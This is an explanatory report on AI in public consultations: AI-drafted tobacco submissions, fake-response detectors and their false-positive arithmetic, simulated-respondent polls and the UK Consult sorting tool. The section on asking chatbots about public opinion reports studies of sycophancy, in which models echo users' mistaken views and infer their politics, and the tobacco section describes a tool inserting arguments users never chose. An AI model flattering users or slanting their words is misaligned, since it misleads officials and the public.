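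Making writing easier may also make respondents more representative of the population. When Boston introduced an app for reporting local problems, reports rose by 33%, and some probably came from people who would not have telephoned. If the effort of writing had mainly kept out people with little time or education, removing it could bring Meng's ρ, the correlation between responding and holding a given opinion, closer to zero. In the town with the library, 10,000 letters could represent residents better than the original 1,000. But this requires writing to be equally easy for both sides, and an organisation can make it much easier for one.

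### Two European tobacco consultations

Two EU consultations have led to claims that the tobacco industry organised the responses. The consultations covered different laws and the evidence for each is different, though people sometimes treat them as one case.

The 2026 consultation on two directives, one on tobacco products and one on advertising them, drew 88,000 responses in a month. Similar consultations usually draw fewer than 1,000. Journalists from the Dutch broadcasters KRO-NCRV and NOS analysed more than 65,000 of the responses. The National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026) reports that the journalists judged 22,500 of these, or 35%, to be written by AI, and traced almost all of those to a single tool from Philip Morris International. The committee is a French group that campaigns against the tobacco industry.

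The tool belonged to a campaign called "Your Voice Your Choice", which mentioned Philip Morris only in small print. Customers reached it through posters in tobacconists' shops, emails and advertisements. They said whether they smoked, which products they used and which aspects of the subject mattered to them, and the tool wrote a first-person response for them to submit. Only one of the 11 aspects they could choose supported stricter rules. In at least 50 cases, the tool also added arguments against regulation that the user had not chosen.

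The people who used the tool were apparently real, and many of them probably did oppose stricter rules, so these 22,500 responses do not amount to a contamination share of 35%. For an analyst, the tool's menu is a bigger problem than its use of AI. A smoker with mixed views would have found ten ways to object and one way to agree, and the finished text would have read like a personal conviction. Officials might also have mistaken the differently worded responses for 22,500 independent arguments, which would be less likely with identical letters.

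The other consultation was about a plan to tax e-cigarette liquid and nicotine pouches, and most of its 18,480 responses opposed the tax. Impact Unfiltered, a tobacco-control consultancy, told Politico that thousands of them used terms the industry had created, including "harm reduction" and "illicit trade". A European Commission tax official said some responses were probably coordinated.

The Critic's opinion piece *Disengaging from the stakeholders* argues that consumers responded because the tax would cost them money. It cites an analysis by Clearing The Air, a harm reduction website, which found little repeated text and no suspicious surges. The analysis found each of the two phrases in fewer than 1,500 responses, and found that only 133 responses came through campaign websites with ready-made text. Respondents also had to create an account with an email address and two-factor verification.

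The vocabulary is weak evidence of a campaign, since public health researchers have used "harm reduction" for decades and an ordinary person might well write about illicit trade. But the tests in the rebuttal are suited to older bots. They provide evidence against mass copying, whereas a language model can vary its wording and an operator can spread out the submissions. The Critic also accepts that consumers and retailers shared the link and that, in a few cases, somebody suggested what to say, so some replies were prompted. Neither these points nor the discovery of Philip Morris's tool in the 2026 consultation shows that the respondents were fake.

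Even if all the responses to the tax consultation were genuine, selection bias would make them a poor guide to European opinion.

### How many real people a detector flags

An agency that fears fake submissions may buy software to detect them. Suppose it receives 100,000 submissions, 10% of them fake, and the detector catches 95% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of genuine submissions. The detector would flag 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes and 4,500 of the 90,000 genuine submissions. Nearly a third of the 14,000 flagged submissions would come from real people, even though a supplier could truthfully call the detector 95% accurate.

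If c is the contamination share, s the share of fakes the detector catches and f the share of genuine submissions it wrongly flags, then:

genuine share of flagged submissions = f(1 − c) / (sc + f(1 − c))

The result depends heavily on how common fakes are:

| Contamination share | Fakes flagged | Real people flagged | Real people as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 84% |
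| 10% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 32% |
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 5% |

The same software could therefore be useful in a consultation with many fake submissions, while in an ordinary one most of the submissions it flags could come from real people. For only 5% of flagged submissions to be genuine when 10% of all submissions are fake, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.6% of genuine ones.

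The calculation so far assumes that the detector identifies fakes, but most text detectors try to identify AI writing, which genuine respondents may also use. Suppose that AI wrote all 10,000 fakes and that 18% of the 90,000 genuine respondents used a chatbot, roughly the share that Liang and colleagues found in complaints. A detector that identified AI text perfectly would flag 26,200 submissions, of which 16,200, or 62%, would come from real people. Discarding the flagged submissions would exclude those people for using a writing aid. If the pattern in the complaints held, people in areas with fewer graduates would be excluded slightly more often.

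The damage also depends on what the agency wants from the responses. In the earlier example, measured support for a plan fell from a genuine 60% to 54% when hostile fakes made up 10% of submissions. If the agency deletes everything this detector flags, measured support is 59.7%, provided that the people it wrongly flags hold the same mix of views as everyone else. The filter therefore works well for estimating opinion among respondents, but it may not work well for a consultation, because one of the 4,500 deleted responses could contain a fact that officials had missed. Staff can avoid this by leaving flagged responses out of the count but still reading them for their arguments.

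An agency can also estimate what share of its submissions are fake without identifying which ones. In the example, the detector flags 14% of submissions. Subtracting the 5% false alarm rate, then dividing by the difference between the 95% detection rate and the false alarm rate, gives (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 10%. This works only if the agency knows the detector's error rates for the kind of text it receives. Rates that a supplier measured on essays by an older model would be a poor guide to consultation responses written with a new one.

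### Timing, limits and identity

Because text detectors answer the wrong question, agencies also look at how submissions arrive and who sends them.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network and timing analysis | Shared connections, bursts, accounts that act in step | Agents that vary their timing and connections | Collects personal metadata and can flag genuine campaigns |
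| Rate limits | Many submissions from one account or number | One actor with many accounts | Blocks households and advisers who share a phone or connection |
| Email and phone checks | Cheap mass registration | Attackers with many phone numbers | Deters people without a phone or with privacy concerns |
| Official digital identity | Invented people and repeat responses | Borrowed or hijacked identities | Excludes people without documents and can end anonymity |
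| Proof of personhood | Repeat responses, without revealing names | Credentials that people lend or sell | May require biometric data |

Even with better software, network analysis cannot always distinguish an organised campaign from spontaneous activity. *Beyond Disinformation*, a survey of detection methods by Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026), points out that people can act in step without anyone organising them, for instance after a divisive news event. Analysts usually can't verify intent directly. The survey therefore recommends combining evidence about the content, the accounts and the coordination between them, and also asking whether anyone has concealed who is behind the activity. For example, a charity that openly asks its members to write conceals less than a company that puts its name in small print.

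Limits on submissions are quick to introduce. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had added some obstacle in 14 of the 84 cases they studied. Japanese authorities, for example, used IP addresses to block some submissions to an energy consultation, but this can also shut out innocent people in the same office or block of flats. A limit on the number of submissions doesn't prevent a 200-page letter, so some British bodies have set word limits. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to check that visitors are human, no longer work reliably because AI can solve them.

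In June 2026, the CFPB announced an identity check for online accounts, two-factor authentication that requires both an email address and a mobile phone number, according to Orrick's *CFPB announces changes to address ‘flaws’ in consumer complaint system* (2026). National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* reports that the credit reporting companies' trade association had asked for both this and a limit on complaints per phone number. A phone check makes it more expensive to invent thousands of complainants. But it shows only that someone controls a phone, so a person with three phones can still pass as three people.

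Opponents say that the checks will keep out people with real problems. The National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* also objects that the CFPB offered no evidence of widespread abuse and did not explain how it would recognise abuse. According to the agency's annual report, companies returned about 469,800 complaints in 2025 because they suspected fraud, nearly 8% of those they received. However, a single credit reporting company made more than 90% of these returns. Either that company attracted far more fraud than its competitors or it used the category more freely, so the 8% is a poor measure of how common fraud was.

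The effect of the new checks will also be hard to judge. If complaints fall in 2027, the CFPB could conclude that the checks stopped abuse, while consumer groups could conclude that they discouraged victims. The warnings the agency added in February 2026, which tell people to dispute errors with the credit reporting company first, could also reduce complaints. The agency could learn more by phoning a random sample of people who began the process and gave up, if it keeps their contact details.

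Schmitz and colleagues favour official digital identity for the most exposed services. It lets an agency enforce one response per person, and can save people effort by filling in details the government already has. More than 100 jurisdictions have such a system, though their quality varies widely. The government has to know who is applying for a benefit, but people may stay silent in a consultation on policing or immigration if they have to give their names to the state.

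Proof of personhood is meant to limit each person to one response without identifying them. An issuer checks once that someone is a distinct person, perhaps from a passport or an iris scan, and gives them a digital credential. When they respond to a consultation, the credential produces a code that stays the same throughout that consultation but is different in every other one. The agency can reject a second response with the same code without learning who sent it.

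Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger checks on where messages come from among the most promising defences against AI personas, but warn that proof of personhood is not a complete solution. Millions of people online have no identity documents, biometric checks create privacy risks, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. They suggest letting verified people post anonymously, re-verifying them periodically, and charging a symbolic fee. A £1 fee would add £10,000 to the price of 10,000 fakes, which a large company could easily afford. A company may not need fakes, since a smoker with a valid credential could still submit text written by Philip Morris's tool.

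## Simulated respondents in place of people

Although agencies try to keep fake respondents out of their consultations, some pollsters and officials now create them deliberately. They question a language model in one role after another to simulate a public, then count the answers.

### How a simulated poll works

*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes one of the more elaborate versions, built by the American survey company Verasight. The company drew 1,000 adult citizens from anonymous census records, which gave each person's age, sex, race, education, income and home area. The records don't include politics, so it used about 15,000 earlier interviews with other people to estimate each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of the economy and news habits. One profile was of a very liberal Black man aged 45 to 64 in South Carolina who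 had a household income below $25,000 and didn't vote in 2024. The company gave each profile to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and asked for the probability of each possible answer to 16 questions. It then weighted the results to match the population.

For a yes-or-no question, the calculation is:

estimated support = Σ w<sub>g</sub>m<sub>g</sub>

Here w<sub>g</sub> is the share of the population in group g, m<sub>g</sub> is the simulated support in that group, and Σ sums over all groups. Census data can make w<sub>g</sub> correct, but m<sub>g</sub> comes from the model, which learned from past text such as news articles, posts and published polls. A simulated poll is therefore another estimate from old digital traces, with the same selection bias in who wrote them, and nobody in the target population has answered the question.

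The analysts' assumptions also affect the results. Verasight instructed the model to give "don't know" a probability of 18% to 35% on obscure policy questions. That range may be realistic, but the share of undecided respondents in the results partly reflects the instruction.

Adding more simulated respondents barely improves accuracy. When Morris and colleagues increased the number from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell from 6.8 to 6.7 percentage points. As in Meng's Big Data Paradox, the stated margin of error would shrink while the actual error stayed almost the same.

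### The first study and its critics

Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced the method, which they called silicon sampling, in *Out of One, Many* (2022), which appeared in a journal in 2023. They gave GPT-3, an early language model, short first-person descriptions of people's backgrounds and compared its answers with those of real participants in US surveys. For American politics, they found that the model reproduced many of the links between people's backgrounds, ideas and attitudes, a property they named algorithmic fidelity. Key (2026) recounts in *It's kind of like magic* that when GPT-3 was asked to describe Democrats or Republicans in four words, it usually did so but occasionally produced a mini-essay or nothing at all, as people do.

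Shibani Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared the opinions expressed by language models with American survey results and found a poor match. In their tests, tuning a model with human feedback, a standard step in making a chatbot, moved its answers closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. All the models represented some groups poorly, including Mormons and widowed people.

James Bisbee and colleagues (2024) showed that simulated data can have plausible averages and still be wrong in other ways. According to *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026), they found that the spread of answers and the relationships between variables differed from those in real data, and that the results changed with the prompt and over time. The OECD reports that 48% of the regression coefficients, which measure how strongly one characteristic goes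 with an opinion when others are held constant, differed significantly from those in the real survey. A third of these, or about one in six of all the coefficients, had the opposite sign, in a test the OECD describes as deliberately favourable. An official who used such data to learn whether renters or pensioners were more hostile to a policy could easily have picked the wrong group.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reviews work by Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found that even the order and labelling of answer options can change a model's answers. Order affects people's survey answers too, but pollsters can measure that effect in the population they are studying, while a model's sensitivity to labels is a property of the model.

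### Why simulated people agree too much

An experiment in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) helps to explain the missing variety. Researchers asked a model 200 times to pick one of two outcomes, and it picked the same one every time, although it correctly gave 70% and 30% when asked once to describe how the outcomes should be distributed. In a simulated poll that relied on such repeated questioning, a group that splits 70–30 would appear unanimous.

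Instead of having a language model answer a question repeatedly as a member of a group, analysts can ask it once to estimate the group's distribution of answers. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared the two approaches on 84 policy questions from a US survey of about 60,000 adults. They divided the public into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology, which gave 1,680 combinations of group and question. For each combination, they had GPT-4o-mini answer 20 times as a member of the group and separately asked it once for the group's distribution. The single request was closer to the real distribution in 77% of cases, and its estimate of the group's average opinion was more accurate by about a tenth of the answer scale.

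The single request is also cheaper, so an official who needs only a percentage has little reason to simulate people one at a time. But the researchers tested only one small model. The survey came out seven months before the model's training data ends, and they acknowledge that the model may have seen summaries of the results.

### Simulations built from interviews

The most promising simulations start with much more than a demographic profile. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI voice interviewer questioned 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The participants also completed surveys and experiments, and repeated them two weeks later. In the latest version of the study, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 different amounts of this material about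 each person and had it predict answers withheld from it.

| | Demographic profile only | Interview and survey answers | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the person's own answer | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% (two weeks later) |
| Spread of answers, relative to real participants | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Effects in experiments, relative to real participants | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

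The first column is the most comparable to most simulated polls. Giving everybody the sample's most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time, so the demographic profile improved accuracy by only about one percentage point. The detailed material improved it far more, to within seven points of the participants' own consistency. It also roughly halved most of the distortions, though simulated people still agreed with one another too much and their views still matched their ideology too closely.

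Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, can improve a model's results further. An open-weight model that Park and colleagues fine-tuned on other participants' interviews and answers reached 75.2%. But a conventional statistical method that used survey answers and no language model reached 72.6%, almost the same as the interview-based simulation, though it had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same questions. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a similar result, in which a purely statistical model matched the best simulated respondents. An agency that already has survey data should therefore try ordinary statistics before paying for a simulation.

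These methods still need people. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60, or about $63,000 in total, and Morris and colleagues estimate that their 15,000 background interviews would cost $65,000 to $70,000. Either sum might be worthwhile if a government could reuse the data for many questions. Shorter interviews may also be enough, since randomly deleting 80% of each transcript reduced accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1% for simulations that used interviews alone. But people's circumstances and views change, so the interviews would become outdated, as other traces do.

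Another approach trains a model on existing surveys to predict how groups answer, without interviewing individuals. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models on 3,362 survey questions and reduced the gap between predicted and real answers by up to 46%, so more than half of the gap remained even in the best case. The improvement carried over to surveys and groups not in the training data.

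*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that its system scored 84.3% at predicting the direction of differences between groups across 400 opinion-survey comparisons, counting a prediction of no difference as half right. This is much better than chance, but the comparisons came from the same families of surveys that the developers had used for training. A minister could also know that young people are keener than old people on a policy without knowing whether most people support it.

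### Subgroups and new questions

Verasight's simulation was very accurate on the two questions that American pollsters ask most often, and much less so on others. These are its average errors across the answer options:

| Question | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
| Cost of military operations in Iran | 4.6 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
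| Tax cuts or social spending | 11.0 |
| How much people had heard about the US strike on Venezuela | 12.8 |

On the first two questions, the simulation did about as well as a real poll of 1,000 people. Morris and colleagues attribute this to party loyalty, since party, ideology and past votes explain over 95% of the variation in those answers. But plenty of polls already cover both questions. A government would want a simulation mainly for questions that nobody has polled, which is where the errors were largest.

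The Venezuela strike happened after the model's training data ended. The question gave the basic facts, but the model had no record of how much attention the public had paid to the strike. Supplying current news made most answers worse, because the model treated the news as an instruction for every simulated person and their answers converged.

A question can also be new without being about a recent event. In Verasight's first study, a simpler simulation built with GPT-4o-mini was about four points off on presidential approval but put the wrong side ahead on a question about relaxing housing rules. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) lists among known failures another Verasight test, in which simulated answers were off by 9.8 to 18.2 points on unfamiliar questions about immigration. Using GPT-5.2, Verasight found an average error of 14.5 points on 52 questions about politics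 and other subjects, such as health, education and technology.

Results were less accurate for subgroups than for the whole public. In the most elaborate simulation, the average error was 6.6 points for the whole public, but 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The national error can be smaller because subgroup errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the population is half Democrats and half Republicans, and 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans support a policy. If the simulation gives 78% and 22%, its overall figure of 50% is exactly right, although both party figures are 12 points off. An official who checked only the overall figure against a poll would miss the party errors.

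Verasight's simulated parties were too similar to each other, whereas the simulated people in Park's study were too partisan. The difference may come from the method, since Verasight asked for probabilities and Park's team had the model choose an answer for each person. Either way, an analyst can't apply a standard correction for "AI bias", because the direction of the error depends on the simulation's design.

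Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits when simulations fail. However, it has published its prompts and question wording, and academic work also finds uneven accuracy. Toubia (2025) tested digital twins, which are simulations of specific individuals, and found them less accurate on politics than on social questions and personality. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views. Detailed information can narrow such gaps. In Park's study, the difference in accuracy between education groups fell from 6.9 points when simulations used demographic profiles to 2.7 points when they used interviews and surveys.

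Outside the United States, a simulation may miss national differences altogether. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a test against the European Social Survey. When the prompt did not name the country, the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Naming the country raised it to 0.52, which still leaves most of the differences between countries unexplained.

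### Testing a simulation before anyone relies on it

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation that works on public participation in AI, has designed a standard test for simulated publics. Collective Intelligence Project's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* sets out the procedure:

1. The tester gives a model a group's demographic profile and the group's real answers to some earlier questions. For example, 70% of young urban American women might find an emotional bond with a pet completely acceptable.
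2. The model predicts how the group's answers to a new question, such as one about emotional bonds with AI chatbots, will split between the options.
3. The tester compares the prediction with the real split.

The framework tests accuracy, whether predictions improve when the model receives new information about a group, and whether the model performs equally well for different populations. It compares whole distributions of answers, which is a good choice because this would reveal a simulation that turned a 70–30 split into unanimity. The project is piloting the framework with its own international surveys about AI. A model could predict those answers well but be wrong about residents' views on a road charge, so a city would have to repeat the test with local questions.

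The test also requires real answers from each group, which may not exist for the people a government knows least about. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) points out that there is no shared standard for what counts as representative enough. The acceptable error has to depend on the decision. An error of seven points may not matter when 80% of residents support a plan, but it makes the simulation useless when they are evenly divided. A simulation should also be more accurate than simple alternatives, such as the result of the last survey on a similar question.

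Test results apply only to the version tested. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four choices that can affect how well simulated answers match real ones: the model, its settings, the amount of demographic detail and how the answer scale is presented. With only three options for each choice, an analyst could run 81 simulations and present the one that best matched a known poll. Updates can also change the results. In Park's study, Claude Opus 5.5 produced answers with too little variety when given only demographic profiles, while the older GPT-4o's answers were only slightly too uniform. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) argues that researchers must validate each procedure and each use, and can't infer validity from a model's general abilities.

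Electric Twin, Ben Warner's synthetic-audience company, advertises 96% accuracy, according to Government Transformation. That figure means little unless officials know which questions and groups it covers and how accuracy was defined. An official considering the product could ask the company to predict the results of a survey that is still under way, then compare the predictions with the results.

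### Uses that survive the evidence

Governments' use of simulated publics is discussed more than it is documented. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) describes a study of 50 cases in 22 countries, conducted with the OECD. It lists simulation among nine uses of AI in public participation, but names only comment sorting, virtual assistants and translation as particularly widespread. Key cites a *Spectator* report that Morgan McSweeney, then the British prime minister's chief of staff, was experimenting with synthetic voters. She also quotes a supplier who finds "very little appetite for anything synthetic" in policy work, because officials want evidence that nobody can challenge.

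Not every government "digital twin" consists of simulated respondents. In a request to Argentina's Chamber of Deputies, García (2026) describes a "social digital twin" that the government announced in May 2026 to simulate the effects of policies using state databases of personal information. According to a separate Chamber document, the ministry said the project is at a preliminary stage. Neither document mentions a language model answering as a citizen. A simulation based on benefit records could be wrong in many ways, but it would not have the faults particular to a simulated poll.

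Singapore's Echo is the clearest documented case of officials using simulated respondents. Its purpose is to find possible objections, a use that fits the evidence well. GovTech Singapore gives the example of a 2021 British lockdown poster that showed women cleaning and teaching children while a man relaxed on a sofa. The UK government withdrew it within days. If a simulated reader had produced this objection, it would have been useful even without an estimate of how many people shared it, because an official could see at once that it was fair. The tool can also prompt unnecessary worries or miss real problems.

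Testing a draft questionnaire is a similar use. Simulated answers to a question about a road charge might show that it has no option for people who would support the charge if the buses improved. The analyst can check this directly and fix the question before paying for a survey. But models don't get bored, so testing with them won't show that the questionnaire is too long. They also simulate personal experience poorly. In a Korean study cited in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, simulated interviews partly reproduced people's opinions but not their personal experiences.

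Simulations may also help officials choose which messages to test on real people. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues repeated, the simulations ranked the effects well, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effect sizes. But five experiments are too few to show that this holds in general, and the simulated effects were about 4.9 times too large. The number of people an experiment needs is proportional to the inverse square of the effect size, so a researcher who relied on those simulated effects would recruit only about one twenty-fourth of the people required.

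The evidence does not justify using simulated respondents to measure support for a new policy, compare small groups or replace a consultation. These uses depend on accurate percentages, which an official can't check without asking the public. Adding simulated answers to a real survey is different because researchers can use the real answers to find and correct the model's errors.

Officials can also encounter simulated survey results that are not labeled as simulated. In March 2026, according to Key, an Axios article cited a finding that most people trust their doctors and nurses. The finding came from the simulation company Aaru, and Axios did not initially disclose that the respondents were simulated.

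### Asking a chatbot what the public thinks

An official can also ask a chatbot directly whether people support a policy, without simulating respondents. The chatbot may draw on polls, news and posts in its training data, or on pages it finds by searching the web. Its answer may leave out the date, question wording and sample of any poll it relies on.

*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) tested how well chatbots estimate public opinion when people ask them directly. It used a public dataset that Cen and others had built by questioning a range of models almost daily during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The models predicted the percentages of voters who would view Kamala Harris and Donald Trump favourably, and the paper compared these predictions with five polls by major organisations.

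All nine model set-ups in the analysis overestimated Harris's popularity. The median prediction was about 60% favourable, 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted well over 80%. Errors for Trump were smaller, at 5 to 10 points, and were overestimates or underestimates depending on the poll. Internet access did not consistently improve the predictions, even though opinion about both candidates was among the country's most heavily reported subjects.

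The comparison is flawed because the prompt asked about voters in a future exit poll, while three of the five polls covered all adults. That could explain an error of a few points, but not an error of 30 points. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The result doesn't contradict the finding by Gong and colleagues that a direct request works better than simulating individuals, because a direct request can be more accurate than simulation and still be far from the polls.

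Another risk is sycophancy, where a model adjusts its answers to please the user. Officials often reveal the answer they prefer when they ask a question, as in "We think residents will welcome this scheme. Will they?" *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) added a user's mistaken opinion to factual questions and found that models agreed with the mistake 63.7% of the time on average. Claiming to be an expert made almost no difference, so a minister is about as exposed to flattery as any other user.

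Models flatter users more on some subjects than on others. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) presented a model with opposite opinions on the same topic. On cats versus dogs, the model agreed with each side at least 95% of the time. On remote work, it agreed with one side every time and with the other only 10% of the time. An official who asks a model about a contested policy might therefore get the model's own leaning instead of flattery, and could easily mistake either for public opinion.

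A model may be able to work out what a user wants to hear even if the user never states an opinion. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), models inferred people's political views from their past conversations, and those people tended to rate the inferences as somewhat or very accurate. An official who drafts speeches with a chatbot all week has probably given it plenty of clues about their views.

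These experiments measured agreement with facts, tastes and political views, not estimates of what the public thinks. An official's preference would probably also shift a chatbot's estimate of public support, but this has not been shown. Officials can test it by starting two conversations without any history, writing in one that the minister favours the policy and in the other that the minister opposes it, and asking in both what percentage of residents are in favour. If the two figures differ, neither is safe to use. Even if they agree, the estimate may be wrong, so the official should ask for the poll behind it and read the original. If there is no poll, the figure is only a prediction, and a brief to ministers should label it as one.

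## Errors added when AI sorts and summarises responses

Officials with thousands of consultation responses often rely on a table that lists themes and how many people raised each one. An AI model that produces this table works from text people submitted, unlike one that simulates a poll, but it can still misread a response or leave out its main point.

### How Consult sorts responses

Consult, the UK government's tool, handles the written answers to one question at a time. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Consult*, an official record of the tool's design, describes what the model does. In the version that the government tested, officials stepped in twice:

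1. The model judges whether each response is for or against the proposal, then lists the themes it finds in batches of responses. It merges duplicates and rewords the themes neutrally. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, they might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper".
2. Officials edit the list. They can add, delete, merge, split or reword themes.
3. The model goes through the responses again and assigns each one to any of the approved themes that apply.
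4. Officials see each response beside a list of themes, with the model's choices already ticked, and change any they disagree with.

The Scottish Government was the first to use Consult on a live consultation, about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The consultation received 2,207 responses, which included answers to six open questions. Four officials worked on the themes, and six checked the model's choices for every response. The UK government has since said that it will use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing each response. Errors like those the Scottish officials corrected during their check could then reach the final table.

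### The Scottish results

Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, compared the model's choices with the officials' corrected versions. They belong to the Incubator for AI, the government team that built the tool. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the model's themes that the official also chose, and recall is the share of the official's themes that the model found:

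F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an official finds three themes in a response, and the model finds two of them and no others. Precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8, compared with an F1 of 1 for a perfect match.

Consult's average score was 0.76, and officials left its themes unchanged for 60% of responses. People also disagree about what a response means. In an earlier test on other responses, two human reviewers scored 0.81 when compared with each other and chose identical themes for 62% of responses. Consult therefore came fairly close to the level of agreement between the human reviewers, although scores from different consultations are only roughly comparable.

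Makinson and colleagues argue that officials care more about the order of the themes than about exact counts, and that the order barely changed. On average, themes moved between 0.4 and 1.25 places, depending on the question. But on one question, where no theme moved more than one place, the top two themes swapped. Consult assigned 318 responses to the most common theme and 277 to the next. After officials corrected the results, the first had 250 and the second had 329. A minister who asked for the public's main concern would have received the wrong answer. On each of two other questions, one of the 16 themes moved five places.

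The design record, published in May 2025, lists OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model that Consult uses. A newer model may make fewer errors, but only another test would show this.

### Reviewers who see the AI's choices first

The Scottish officials saw which themes the model had ticked before deciding for themselves, and spent a median of 23 seconds on each response. They may have accepted plausible themes that they would not have chosen unprompted, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Anchoring would raise both the F1 score and the share of unchanged responses without making the tool any more accurate.

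The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that the department's sorting tool had an F1 score of 0.75 when people had labelled the responses without seeing the tool's choices, and 0.93 when they had corrected those choices. Anchoring, where the tool's choices sway reviewers, may explain only part of the gap, because the two tests used different responses and different reviewers.

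In the blind test, the tool agreed with trained crowd-workers on eight questions slightly more often than they agreed with each other, which is still some evidence in its favour. It did worse on a question about transport strategy that the department's own researchers had labelled. Agreement there was measured with kappa, which allows for chance and equals 1 for a perfect match. Two researchers scored 0.77 against each other, while the tool scored 0.60 against the human labels. That comparison covers only 50 responses.

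A later evaluation of Consult had many more reviewers but the same problem. In the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people checked Consult's work on a consultation about disability benefits. They made no changes to its work on 73% of responses, and its F1 score against the reviewers was 0.816. When two people reviewed the same response, they gave identical answers 65% of the time, and their F1 score against each other was 0.710. The Incubator concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

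However, both reviewers in each pair had started from Consult's choices. Suppose two people each change Consult's themes on 20% of responses, independently and in different ways. Each would agree with Consult on 80% of responses, but they would agree with each other on only 64% (0.8 × 0.8). Consult would appear to agree with people more than they agree with each other because both started from its choices. Officials had also given feedback on the themes between the two phases, which could have made the later responses easier to sort.

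The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* makes another uneven comparison. Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses for the Independent Water Commission's review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. The press release states that the tool agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison gave the tool two chances to match and each group only one. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison and are also higher for Consult, at 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, compared with 0.74 between the groups themselves.

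Experts spent 22 hours checking the water results. At the Scottish reviewers' median speed, that is enough time to check about 3,400 responses, or 7% of the total.

In one earlier test, however, Consult identified themes less accurately than two policy advisers. Each adviser identified the themes in 600 responses, and a senior adviser decided the correct answers. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, Consult matched the senior adviser's answers 62% of the time, while the two advisers matched them 70–73% of the time. But the advisers made clerical mistakes, such as skipping a response, in 29 of their 1,200 entries, and Consult made none.

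### Concerns that no theme covers

In the Scottish trial, Consult and the officials could label a response "Other" if it gave a reason not on the list of themes. Consult did this 47 times and the officials 793 times. In about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No reason given" because they judged that the person had given a reason.

Officials were partly responsible for the gaps. They later found that the model's first, longer list of themes had covered most of the "Other" responses, but that they had edited those themes out. They also used "Other" for general negative comments, and sometimes by mistake. But the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* explains that officials sometimes retained less common themes from the long list because they considered them particularly important.

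A missing theme does more harm than a few wrong labels. If Consult assigns 20 responses to the wrong common theme, the counts change slightly, but a concern with no theme is left out of the table however many people raised it. This is most likely to happen to unusual or minority concerns, which officials are also least likely to know about already.

Such a loss barely changes the average F1 score. Suppose 2,000 people respond to a city's plan for a road charge, and ten of them mention both the cost and the lack of a bus home for night-shift nurses. If the tool records only the cost, the F1 score for each of those ten responses falls from 1 to 0.67, but the average for the consultation falls by less than 0.002. In the benefits evaluation, the Incubator also left out themes with fewer than 5% of responses when it compared rankings, because small changes in a rare theme's count can move it several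 places. The comparison therefore does not show how Consult treats rare concerns.

Checking a sample does not solve the problem either. The Department for Transport has officials read a random sample of responses to find themes that the tool missed. In its worked example, 120 responses are enough to find every theme that at least 5% of respondents raise, with 95% confidence. If a share s of respondents raise a concern, the chance that it appears at least once in a sample of n responses is 1 − (1 − s)<sup>n</sup>. For a sample of 120, this gives:

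| Share of respondents who raise the concern | Chance that it appears in the sample |
|---|---|
| 5% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 11% |

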